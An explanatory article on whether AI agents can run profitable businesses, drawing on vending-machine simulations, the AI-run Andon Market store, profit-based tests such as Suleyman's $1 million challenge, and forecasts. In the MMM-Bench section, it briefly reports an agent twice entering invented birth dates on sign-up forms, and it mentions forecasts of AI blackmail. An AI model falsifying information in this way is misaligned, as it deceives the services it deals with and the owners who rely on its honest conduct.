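# Whether AI Could Run a Profitable Business or a Leading Company With Little Human Oversight

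## What it means for an AI to run a business

In an AI-run business, an AI agent makes the operating decisions, no matter who owns the business or does the physical work. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that acts through tools, such as email, a browser or a payment card, over many steps. Since 2025 researchers have put agents in charge of simulated vending machines and, in an experiment called Project Vend, a small office shop. In 2026 the startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco storefront at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

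Some people think running a business is a good test of AI in general. One well-known proposal is to test whether an AI can make $1 million. More ambitious proposals would require it to run a company, an investment fund or a newspaper that ranks among the leaders in its field. Whether any AI has passed such a test depends heavily on what counts as "running" a business and what counts as a profit.

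### How an agent operates a business

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so other software has to send the emails and pay the bills. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In a shop the loop goes roughly like this:

1. The software shows the model its instructions and the latest news: yesterday's sales, new messages, the bank balance.
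2. The model works out what to do next. Perhaps the cola will run out by Friday.
3. It writes a tool call, which is a line of structured text asking for a particular email to go to a particular wholesaler. Ordinary software carries out the request.
4. The result comes back as more text, such as the wholesaler's price or an error message.
5. The model saves whatever it will need later in a notes file, and the loop starts again.

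*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test by the founders of Andon Labs, is close to the simplest version of running a business, in which an AI agent manages one simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and orders stock by email from simulated wholesalers. Because restocking is physical work, it instructs a second agent that stands in for a human worker. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses around 25 million tokens, the word fragments that models take in and produce.

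No model can take in that much text at once. Vending-Bench shows the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so anything older survives only if the agent saved it and later looks it up. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gave the Project Vend agent note-taking tools for the same reason. Saving notes has proved easier than retrieving them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer in Vending-Bench, wrote a long summary of each day and never retrieved one. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, at the San Francisco store, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it had written. Memory can't fully explain why runs fail, though, because Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a model's memory filled up and when its run broke down. Long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep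 pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps, seems to be partly a separate skill.

The software around the model is the scaffold: its tools, memory, instructions and sometimes helper agents. The instructions can be very short. In Project Vend, they told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to generate profits, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (Willison, *Project Vend*). Anthropic attributed many of that agent's early mistakes to a limited scaffold. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost, and a rule that the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Andon Labs' later businesses have a lead agent over helper agents for purchasing, customers and logistics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending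 machine*). A shop's results therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold, and a bad month may be due to a missing tool.

### The jobs inside the job

Running a business involves at least seven jobs: choosing what to sell, buying it, pricing it, hiring, keeping accounts, obeying the law, and changing strategy when the current one stops working. An AI agent can do some of these jobs well and others very badly.

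*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these separately in a simulated network of 20 vending machines over 180 days. Stocking the right goods mattered more than pricing them perfectly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 set prices closest to the best available for the goods it stocked, and it wasted almost nothing. But it chose the weakest range of products, left machines empty on a quarter of the days counted across all sites, and finished fourth of five models. GPT-6.1 Sol lost far more to poor pricing than any other model, yet it ended with about twice the assets of the runner-up. Its pricing losses were probably larger partly because its machines sold more, since the losses were measured in yuan per machine.

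Purchasing errors can be more mundane. In one AutoVend run, the model Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times. The last order added 80 units of an item when the warehouse already held 2,158.

Hiring may be more feasible for an AI than one might expect. The agent at an Andon Labs café posted job listings, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, Lichtenberg reported. Bookkeeping has caused trouble, though it sounds easier. When Fortune's staff flooded another Andon Labs agent with requests, it recorded purchases it had not made, the kind of error that affects every later decision based on the books.

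Unlike other mistakes, legal ones cost nothing until somebody notices them. Employees caught two in Project Vend. One agent offered a staff member $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge, and the agents were ready to sign a contract on the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids.

As for changing strategy, Shi and colleagues found that assets grew more slowly in a late month of their simulation than in an early one in 13 of 15 runs. They caution that conditions and stock levels had also changed, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn. Some individual cases are harder to explain this way. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash requested four deliveries that the warehouse could not fill, corrected itself, and made the same four requests five days later.

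### From automating tasks to managing alone

A business can use AI in at least four ways, and only the last two involve the AI managing anything.

The simplest role for an AI in a business is automating a task, such as matching invoices to orders, by following steps a person has set. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes these fixed workflows from agents that choose their own steps. In the next role, the AI gives advice, such as recommending a price, and a human manager decides. An AI can also manage under a human manager, who approves some or all of its decisions. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a student-built trading system in which agents negotiate deals with each other and a human supervisor approves, changes or rejects each one. An AI that manages alone makes every decision, including what to do when the plan fails, while humans own the business,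 monitor it or do its physical work.

Engineers have graded machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels used for self-driving cars are a later example. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the human still has to do. The shop versions below are illustrations.

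| Level | Human's role | In a shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager runs the shop and calls on the agent for single tasks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the manager can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the manager for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or a step needs a signature |
| 5 | Observer | The manager can read the logs and press an off-switch |

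Automation and advice sit at the first two levels, managing under a human at levels 3 and 4, and managing alone at level 5.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability, so even a brilliant agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action. Anyone can leave a crude program to run unattended, so low human oversight is an achievement only if the business does well without it. To measure this, they propose running the agent with no help, then allowing approvals, then advice, and recording the least help it needs to reach a set score.

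They also point out that levels 4 and 5 can differ very little. An agent that needs only one routine approval before it can earn money poses much the same risks as one that needs none. But a little oversight can also matter a great deal, since a supervisor who blocks one ruinous order a month may save the company with a single click.

Luna's store, Andon Market, shows how hard it can be to place a real business on the scale. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own name, describes ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and changing staff schedules without prior human approval. It says the agent refers broken tools and strategic uncertainties to a human "Board". That would put the store at level 4. But a reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted at length in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), concluded that people still had to rubber-stamp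 every decision. A full log of who decided what could settle the matter. Readers had asked for one, but the post gave only a few examples.

### Revenue, profit, net worth and valuation

Revenue is what customers pay a business over some period. Profit is revenue minus costs, and most disputes about AI-run businesses are about which costs to subtract. Gross profit is revenue minus only what the business paid for the goods it sold. Full-cost profit is revenue minus all costs, including rent, wages, the value of human helpers' unpaid time, and inference cost, which is the cost of running the model while it works. Net worth is what the business owns minus what it owes at a given moment. A company's valuation is what investors would pay for the whole company. It depends largely on the profits they expect in the future, so a company can lose money every month and still have a high valuation.

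In this example of one month at an invented gift shop, an AI agent manages the shop, a clerk works the floor, the founders pay the rent, and an AI lab pays for the computing.

| Item | Amount | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $30,000 | $30,000 (revenue) |
| Cost of the goods sold | −$19,500 | $10,500 (gross profit) |
| Card fees, packaging, electricity | −$900 | $9,600 |
| Clerk's wages | −$4,800 | $4,800 (profit in the agent's books) |
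| Rent | −$3,500 | $1,300 |
| Inference | −$1,500 | −$200 |
| Founders' unpaid help, 30 hours at $40 | −$1,200 | −$1,400 (full-cost profit) |

The agent can truthfully report a profit of $4,800 and the founders a loss of $1,400 for the same shop, because they count different costs. The shop still shows a profit after rent. The cost of running the AI model turns that into a loss, and the value of the hours the founders spent fixing the till and calming a supplier brings the loss to $1,400.

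If the agent also bought $6,000 more stock than it sold, its books would still show net worth rising by $4,800, because unsold stock counts at cost, but its cash would fall by $1,200. Vending-Bench, which scores agents by cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices, produced a similar result. The run with the highest net worth had built up inventory, and a different run was the only one by either of the two leading models to end with more cash than it started with. An investor might disregard these figures and pay millions for the gift shop, on the theory that the same software could run a thousand more.

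The invented figures are optimistic, because the shop would lose $5,400 at Andon Market's rent of $7,500. The shop's gross margin of 35% is about right, since Luna told Sherwood News that tea and chocolate often bring in 30% to 40%. Luna also estimated that the store needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If that means $500 in sales, the estimate must be wrong, because at those margins the store would make at most $6,000 a month in gross profit, which is less than the rent. If it means $500 left after paying for the goods, the store would have about $7,500 a month after rent for two employees, inference and everything else.

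The cost of running the model matters less when a business is busy. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and grew its assets about 2.9 times as much, so DeepSeek ranks first in growth per dollar of computing. But the published figures imply that GPT cost only about $240 per run, less than 1% of what it gained, and any sensible owner would pay that. Andon Market was quieter, with no other customers there when SFGate's reporter walked in, and its revenue was far below the cost of the model.

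Whether a large company counts as profitable also depends on the definition. The research site Sacra, citing Anthropic's filing to go public, reports that the company had an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. The adjusted figure excludes employees' stock compensation, among other things.

### Why people use profit as a test, and what it misses

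Most tests of AI examine one skill at a time and score it against answers that someone wrote. Running a shop requires doing all seven jobs together for months, and the results depend on how customers, suppliers and the bank respond. Anthropic said it ran its own experiment because the economic usefulness of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention. Backlund and Petersson argue that it is worth finding out early whether AI can acquire money, because many scenarios in which it becomes dangerous require it to do so.

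However, financial results are a noisy measure of how well an AI runs a business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the Vending-Bench machine five times under identical instructions and finished with $2,218 on average, but its worst run ended at $476, below the starting sum. A real shop has only one run, so its result could be far from the average. Its sales may also partly reflect the novelty of the AI rather than good management. According to Luna's post, some visitors come because they are curious about the AI.

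A profit also means little without something to compare it with. All 15 AutoVend runs ended with more than their starting capital, but a simple program with fixed rules for stock and prices, and no language model, did better than 12 of them.

A loss is just as ambiguous, because an able manager with a bad lease can lose money. Observer reported that Andon Labs opened its store mainly to learn what the agent can and cannot handle, and that retail margins were secondary. The fair comparison would be with a human manager who had the same premises, budget and staff. Backlund and Petersson tried a version of this in simulation. One person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours and finished with $844, more than the average for most of the early 2025 models, though this was a single attempt.

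## The tests that have been proposed, and what forecasters expect

The best-known test of whether AI can make money comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI. In 2023 he proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million by selling a product online. Others have proposed tests involving a hedge fund, a bestselling book, factories and a trillion-dollar company. Few proposals specify how much a human may help or who decides whether the AI has passed, and those details can matter more than the amount of money.

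### Suleyman's $1 million test

Suleyman meant his test to replace the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He complained that passing the Turing test shows nothing about whether a machine can plan. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* lists the steps in his alternative: the AI has to think of an original product, write a business plan for selling it online, find manufacturers, and list the item for sale. Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years, by 2025.

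Suleyman was interested in programs that achieve complex tasks with "minimal human intervention", according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*. "Minimal" could mean one signature or a phone call every morning, so it isn't clear how much people may help.

The target is also unclear. Turning $100,000 into $1 million most naturally describes a bank balance, but The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes the goal as a $1 million profit, and a company eager to announce a success could count $1 million in sales as meeting the target. Fortune's account of the test mentions no deadline or judge.

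Suleyman later restated the idea to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whose newsletter, Metatrends, published the exchange as *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*. He asked whether an agent with $100,000 could "deliver a 10X return on investment". Sales alone wouldn't meet this test, because a return depends on what the investor gets back. But the wording doesn't require the agent to sell a product or stay within the law.

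Diamandis thinks an AI has already passed. In 2024 the researcher Andy Ayrey released Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. The chatbot promoted a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, whose total value rose above $800 million. The chatbot's wallet grew to more than $1 million.

Truth Terminal clearly doesn't pass the 2023 version of the test, since it designed nothing, dealt with no manufacturer and had no shop. Its case is harder to dismiss under the "10X return" version. The main objection is that the wallet's value depended on what other people would pay for a coin the chatbot was advertising, and someone who holds a lot of a small coin usually can't sell it all at the quoted price.

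Gambling winnings would also count as a return. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the forecasting company Preseen says it multiplied its seed money by 100,000 on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on real events. That would far exceed what Suleyman required, though luck can play a large part in such returns. It would also show very little about whether an AI can manage a factory or deal with an angry customer.

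Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, raised a different objection, that most people would fail Suleyman's test too. Failing it is therefore weak evidence that an AI can't run a business. An AI that turned $100,000 into $300,000 in a year would fail despite running its business very well.

### How hard it is to make $1 million from $100,000

If a business keeps 10 cents of every dollar of sales after paying all its costs, the three readings of "$1 million" require very different amounts of sales.

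| What has to reach $1 million | Profit needed | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Final balance | $900,000 | $9 million |
| Profit | $1 million | $10 million |

On the revenue reading, the AI only has to double its money. On the profit reading it has to sell ten times as much.

The AI can't buy $9 million of inventory with $100,000, so it has to buy some goods, sell them, and put the proceeds into a larger order. If each cycle returns 25% on the money spent, the balance after *n* cycles is $100,000 × 1.25ⁿ. It reaches about $305,000 after five cycles, $931,000 after ten and $1.16 million after eleven, so growing the money tenfold takes eleven cycles.

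A return of 25% is generous. It means spending $100,000 on goods, advertising, shipping and everything else, then selling the goods for $125,000, a margin of 20% on sales. At a 10% margin, each cycle returns only about 11%, and tenfold growth takes 22 cycles.

How long this takes depends on the product. If the AI can order, receive and sell its stock in a month, 11 cycles take 11 months and 22 take nearly two years. To finish in six months, it would need to earn a return of about 47% every month.

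The calculation also assumes that demand grows fast enough for everything to sell. The AI has to find buyers for $125,000 of goods in the first cycle and $1.16 million in the eleventh, more than nine times as much. By then it may have reached the people who most wanted the product. If it loses 25% in a single month, it needs two good months to make up the loss.

An agent could reach the target faster by using other people's money. A shop that takes customers' money before it pays the manufacturer needs little capital of its own, and a supplier who gives it 60 days to pay is in effect lending it money. An agent might also borrow from a bank or find an investor. Suleyman's wording allows all of this, although an AI that raised $900,000 from investors would have a balance of $1 million without selling anything.

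Whether an AI passes depends heavily on the definition. Suppose an AI sells phone cases for a year, takes in $6 million and finishes with $1.02 million in the bank, no unsold stock and no debts. It passes on revenue and final balance but fails on profit, which is $920,000. If the AI's developer paid $150,000 for the computing and the judge subtracts that, the balance falls to $870,000 and the AI passes only on revenue.

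### Versions with written rules

Forecasting sites have had to make the test more precise, because someone must decide which forecasts were right. Metaculus, a site where people predict events and earn scores for accuracy, has hosted the question *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) since April 2024. An AI has to make the money on a retail web platform, from a starting investment of $100,000, in "a few months" and before January 1, 2030. If "a few months" means six, the AI needs returns like the 47% a month above, which makes this test much harder than one with no deadline.

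Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* is a market on a site where people bet play money. Its title mentions "a few months", but its detailed criteria allow 12. Over that period, an AI that turned over its stock monthly would need to make about 22% a month. The criteria require $1 million in profit, not revenue.

The market's creator allows the AI to employ people, pay contractors or use volunteers, as long as it remains the final decision-maker. An AI with 50 human employees could therefore pass, but not if its owner picked the product. The AI can hire a designer, for example, but it must decide whether the design is good enough or approve another way of deciding, such as a poll. The system's owners may carry out any step that the law reserves for humans.

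The criteria are looser about evidence. A credible news article, a research paper or a company's own blog post would be enough, so a company could report its own success and leave out any costs it chose.

The newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), uses real money. Andon Labs published it on December 5, 2026. In it, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, send no unsolicited sales messages, and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

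All 15 businesses lost money, and the ranking shows a weakness of scoring by profit alone. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales, so an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Suleyman's fixed target doesn't have this problem, because an AI that does nothing still has $100,000 and fails. But under a fixed target, a near miss is still a failure, whereas MMM-Bench can at least track whether losses shrink from one generation of models to the next.

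Faisal writes that MMM-Bench's rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for it and that Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks the other models had sent to a human. An agent that asks for help and one that proceeds alone can earn the same profit, so the ranking doesn't distinguish between them.

Ranking AIs by profit also doesn't penalize dishonesty. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do. In mid-2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI would be reported to have blackmailed someone for more than $1,000 by the end of 2028. If passing a profit test is supposed to show that an AI can run a business, the test needs a rule about legal conduct.

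### Larger companies, funds and factories

Other proposals concern organizations much larger than an online shop. In *When will the first company with a market cap above the given*, the Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) invited forecasts for when an AI chief executive would openly run a company with a market capitalization (the total price of its shares) of at least $1 billion, and one of at least $1 trillion.

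The headline question doesn't require the AI to have built the company, so a board could satisfy it by appointing an AI to run a business that humans had already made worth $1 billion. The board could even do this for publicity while human managers kept making the decisions. An AI that made every decision behind a human figurehead wouldn't count, because it wouldn't be running the company "openly". Both problems arise because the question tests who holds a title. The much-discussed one-person billion-dollar company has a different problem as a test, since it limits the number of employees but leaves a human in charge.

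Nathan Young, a forecaster, proposed testing whether an AI can run every function of a profitable $1 billion market-neutral hedge fund. Such a fund's returns are designed not to depend on whether the whole market rises or falls, so the AI couldn't pass just by owning shares in a good year. Young reasoned that running the fund would require much of what people mean by artificial general intelligence, because the AI would have to find profitable ideas, act on them, and deal with human institutions on a large scale.

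His description leaves open how long the fund must stay profitable, and one good year could be luck. It also matters where the $1 billion comes from. Growing a fund to that size from a few million dollars would be an extraordinary achievement. But if a wealthy backer provided the whole sum on the first day, only the returns would be evidence of skill.

In 2023 the consultancy Arb Research and the forecaster Nuño Sempere compiled several hundred questions about the future of AI, with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Most have nothing to do with business, but several are close to the tests above:

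- Will an AI do an ordinary office worker's job, in one office, for a month?
- Will an AI write a *New York Times* bestseller, or a web comic with more than a million readers?
- How many factories will AI run with no human supervisor on site?
- When will a language model finish a task that takes it a week, a month or six months of continuous work?

The compilers measured the last one by output. A person who writes 100 words a minute for eight hours produces about 60,000 tokens, so they counted a month's work as 1.8 million. A Vending-Bench run uses around 25 million tokens, which would be more than a year of work by that measure, but that total includes everything the model reads, much of it reread at every step. The test has to count only the tokens the model writes, and even then a model could reach 1.8 million by being wordy.

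The office question, by contrast, sets a clear duration but doesn't define what counts as doing the job. Colleagues often correct each other's work without recording it. A new employee who needed ten corrections a day would still have a job at the end of the month, but observers might disagree about whether an AI that needed as many had succeeded.

The compilers knew that many of their questions were vague, so they worded a lot of them around a "resolution council", a panel that would investigate and make a judgment. They also sorted their most important questions by how practical they would be to settle, and put the number of unsupervised factories among those that nobody could settle with reasonable effort.

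The bestseller question is unusual because it requires a place in a ranking. A similar question on Metaculus is whether an AI-created song will enter the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, before 2027. A ranking has an advantage over a sum of money because it becomes harder to reach as competitors improve. If every record company uses AI, the AI-created song has to beat their songs too. But producing one hit song or bestseller doesn't show that an AI could run a company, which also involves tasks such as paying suppliers.

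Testing whether an AI can run a leading company or newspaper first requires choosing a ranking. A newspaper could be near the top by visitors and far down by revenue. An AI that could publish thousands of articles a day would attract visitors much more easily than paying subscribers, so a ranking by revenue seems like the better test of a business.

### The tests compared

A dash means that the test's headline wording doesn't settle the matter.

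| Test | Starting capital | Threshold | Duration | Permitted human help | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, 2023 | $100,000 | $1 million (revenue, balance or profit) | — | "Minimal" | — |
| Suleyman, restated | $100,000 | Tenfold return | — | — | — |
| $1 million before 2030 | $100,000 | $1 million | "A few months" | — | The forecasting site |
| $1 million net income | At most $100,000 | $1 million of profit | 12 months | Staff, and steps the law reserves for humans; the AI has the final say | The market's creator |
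| MMM-Bench | $1,000 per business | Highest average profit | 77 hours | Officially none | The benchmark's makers |
| AI chief executive | — | Company worth $1 billion or $1 trillion | — | — | The forecasting site |
| Young's fund | — | Profitable $1 billion market-neutral fund | — | None in running the fund | — |
| Office work | — | An ordinary office job | One month | — | — |
| Bestseller or web comic | — | A place on the list, or a million readers | — | — | The newspaper's list, for the book |
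| Unsupervised factories | — | A count of factories | — | No supervisors on site | — |
| Hit song | — | A place in the Hot 100 | — | — | Billboard's chart |

### How loose rules lead to disputes

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether someone has passed a test or a forecast was right. Prediction markets have often used badly written ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column by the blogger Scott Alexander, collects several disputes over such criteria from 2025 and early 2026, and most have close parallels in tests of AI-run businesses.

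Forecasting questions can be hard to settle when their terms are vague. Traders on the site Polymarket bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He then appeared in a dark jacket, and it was unclear whether it counted. Most news organizations avoided the word "suit" at first, some used it later, and the people deciding the result changed sides several times before settling on no. "Run by an AI" is at least as vague. At Andon Market, for example, the business's agent and a visiting reporter gave conflicting accounts of who made the decisions.

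Another dispute concerned the size of the audience for the 2025 Oscars. Under its rules, Kalshi would settle its market using a figure published by a major news source. *The New York Times* published a preliminary number within minutes and a higher, corrected one the next day, and Kalshi kept to the first. A market on an AI's profits could easily run into the same problem. A company might announce that its AI had made $1 million, and an accountant might find months later that the figure left out rent and computing costs.

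In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the US government announced that it would run the country. Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over territory, so it ruled that no invasion had happened. Traders who had relied on the ordinary meaning lost their bets. Truth Terminal is the reverse case. It fits the words "10X return", but hardly anyone who read about a test of entrepreneurship would have had it in mind.

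People can also bring about a result on purpose. Traders had bet on which words would come up in a call between the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and its investors, and Coinbase's chief executive ended the call by reading out the words that hadn't yet been said. Similarly, a rich admirer of an AI shop could buy $1 million of its mugs. Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal suggests this is plausible. A serious test would have to exclude sales to the owners, their friends and anyone else who wants the AI to succeed.

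Alexander describes staff at these companies as obsessed with making rules clearer, but disputes still arise because nobody can anticipate every situation. By his account, Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand, and only a few go wrong. But most of those markets depend on one simple fact, such as a score. Deciding whether an AI ran a profitable business would mean settling several arguable questions, including who made the decisions, which costs count and who the customers were.

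So the choice of judge matters a lot. At Kalshi an employee decides, while at Polymarket the holders of a cryptocurrency vote, staking their coins on an answer and losing them if they are in the minority. Voters therefore try to guess what other voters will choose, which is usually but not always the truth. In one case, traders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office, then pushed through a false ruling that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States.

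For a test of an AI-run business, a small panel with access to the accounts and the agent's logs would probably work better than either. The panel could ask questions that a rulebook left out. But forecasters would then have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the AI's performance.

### What forecasters expect

In published estimates, forecasters have mostly thought that an AI was unlikely to pass the $1 million test this decade, and that AI chief executives of large companies were decades away.

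| Event | Date of estimate | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI turns $100,000 into $1 million before 2030 | October 2024 | 16.3% | 57 |
| | Mid-2025 | 17.8% | 58 |
| | November 2025 | 13% | 64 |
| AI earns $1 million of net income, reported by August 2026 | April 2025 | 15% | 11 |
| AI chief executive of a $1 billion company | September 2025 | August 2050 | 18 |
| AI chief executive of a $1 trillion company | September 2025 | June 2065 | 18 |
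| AI-created song in the Hot 100 before 2027 | June 2026 | 61.6% | 34 |

Young gave his fund test a 20% chance of success by 2030. The estimate comes from a model of AI's future that he built in about two days, and he thinks forecasts more than three years ahead are generally terrible.

The first three rows don't establish a trend. The Metaculus estimate of October 2024 had a range of 3% to 30%. By mid-2025 the range had widened to between 8% and 61%, although only one more person had made a forecast, so a few people had presumably raised their forecasts by a lot. When forecasters disagree this much, a handful of newcomers could cause a fall from 17.8% to 13%. The fall could also be due to the passing of time, because every month without a success leaves less time before 2030.

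The 13% is the chance that somebody gives an AI $100,000 and lets it try, that the AI succeeds, and that the judge accepts it did so without too much help, so it depends on more than whether an AI is capable of the task. If each step had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the forecast would be 12.5%. People who think that AI will probably be able to do it, but that nobody will run a clean experiment, could therefore give the same number as people who think that AI will be bad at business.

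The estimates for AI chief executives deserve even less weight. In December 2024 the combined Metaculus forecast for one of the two company sizes gave a 25% chance of an AI chief executive by May 2034, 50% by July 2057 and 75% by November 2091. Quoting only the median would suggest far more confidence than the forecasters had. They also gave a 6.9% chance that it would happen before January 2025, which was at most a few weeks away. Some of them had probably made a forecast when the question opened and never updated it. They have little reason to, since the question may stay open until 2100 and few of them can expect to see their score.

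About 1,800 people have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive, which Metaculus defines by a short list of tests. Between June and July 2026, their combined estimate moved from June 2028 to September 2027. On the same site, the estimate for the first general AI system, a more demanding standard, was November 2030. Together with the figures for chief executives, that date would mean that a company worth $1 billion waits about 20 years after general AI exists before openly putting an AI in charge.

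That is possible, because shareholders, regulators and courts may want a human to hold responsible long after an AI could do the work. But the two estimates come from different people at different times, and we can't tell from 18 forecasts made in September 2025 whether anyone had that delay in mind. For a group this small, written reasons would be more useful than the median, because they would show whether the forecasters doubted that AI would be capable enough, that the law would allow it, or that owners would give up control.

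## How to count the owners, directors and editors who remain

Most proposed tests allow the AI a little human help, which can be enough to decide the result. Suppose an agent running a shop makes 1,200 decisions a month, and one decision in a thousand would ruin the business. The shop's chance of surviving a month is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%, and its chance of surviving a year is less than one in a million. If a supervisor catches 19 of every 20 ruinous decisions, the chance of surviving a year rises to about 49%. The supervisor steps in only about once a month, so the owners could truthfully say that the AI made 99.9% of the decisions.

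What people do therefore matters as much as how often they do it. An owner who caps the AI's spending still leaves it to decide what to buy, but one who picks the products does part of the job the test is meant to measure.

### Six human roles

A human shop manager also has help, including a landlord, an accountant, floor staff and someone who fixes the computers. It seems fair to allow an AI the same help and to count against it only the decisions a human manager in that job would have had to make.

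Every business has an owner, who puts up the money, keeps the profit and can close the business down. An owner can do all this without managing, but owners often make large decisions before the AI starts work. Andon Labs signed the lease on Andon Market's storefront before handing the shop to Luna, and location matters a great deal in retail. Owners can also supply judgment by choosing which businesses to keep. If a firm opens 20 AI-run shops and closes the 19 that lose money, the survivor may look well managed when it was only lucky, and its records would show no human help.

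According to Nanyang Business School (2026), the two main jobs of a company's board of directors are monitoring the managers and advising them. Monitoring mostly limits what managers can do. A director who forbids any order above $5,000 is setting a limit, while one who says which order to place is managing. Vetoes are harder to classify. After a single veto, the agent still has to think of something better, but a director who rejects nine proposals and accepts the tenth has more or less chosen it.

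Engineers are also hard to count, because the scaffold contains business policy as well as tools. An engineer who reconnects a broken card reader is providing technical support, but one who tells the agent always to check a supplier's delivery time before quoting one, as Anthropic did in Project Vend, is doing management work. The simplest safeguard is to freeze the agent's instructions on the first day of the test and allow only repairs that restore a tool to how it worked before. Switching to a better model halfway through causes a similar problem, because the final result then reflects the decisions of two different models.

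Someone also has to sign things. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that an AI agent isn't an agent in US law, because only a person can be an agent or a principal (the party for whom an agent acts). When the software orders candles, the contract has to bind the person or company behind it. A signatory who signs whatever the AI has negotiated adds no business judgment, but one who reads the contract and refuses to sign may add a lot, like the employees who pointed out that Project Vend's onion deal was illegal. People who could be liable for what they sign have a good reason to read it, so this role tends to grow.

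Physical workers are mostly irrelevant to the test if they follow the AI's instructions. In Andon Market's post, Luna wrote that the two employees create a warmth in the shop that it can't replicate through a kiosk screen, but a human manager would rely on them for that too. However, workers can also make management decisions that probably nobody will record. For example, a clerk who notices that the agent has ordered far too much soap and sends half of it back has reversed a purchasing decision.

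In a media business, an editor who checks finished articles for libel mainly constrains what is published. An editor who chooses among drafts can greatly improve it, even if AI writes every word. Suppose that one AI draft in ten is worth publishing. An outlet that prints every draft will publish a good article 10% of the time. If an editor who can recognize a good draft reads ten for every one published, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

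### The Board at Andon Market

Luna wrote its post 13 days after the shop opened, in reply to skeptics on the discussion site Hacker News. The problems Luna takes to "the Board" are broken tools and "strategic uncertainties", which need very different kinds of help.

Fixing a broken tool is an engineer's job and reveals little about whether the AI can manage. But resolving strategic uncertainties, where the right course for the business is unclear, is arguably a manager's most important job. If the Board does this, Luna is closer to a capable assistant manager than to a chief executive. The post describes only one referral in detail, about a broken checkout tool, so readers can't tell how often the Board decided strategy.

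The Board also does some of the shop's physical tasks, so the same people act as directors, engineers and workers. If a log recorded only "asked the Board", a reader could not tell which role they were filling.

In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that the Board signs off on large capital spending, policy shifts and changes to store hours. Luna also said it had been reordering bottled water automatically when a Board member, Leah Stamm, asked it to think about whether the shop needed any. It concluded that the shop could offer free tap water and canceled the order.

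It's hard to say who made that decision. Luna did the analysis and found the alternative, but Stamm noticed the problem, and noticing that a routine no longer makes sense is a large part of managing. Another time, Stamm told Luna to stop deferring and make its own decisions about prices and stock. This would reduce future interventions, but it was also the kind of coaching a boss gives a hesitant new manager.

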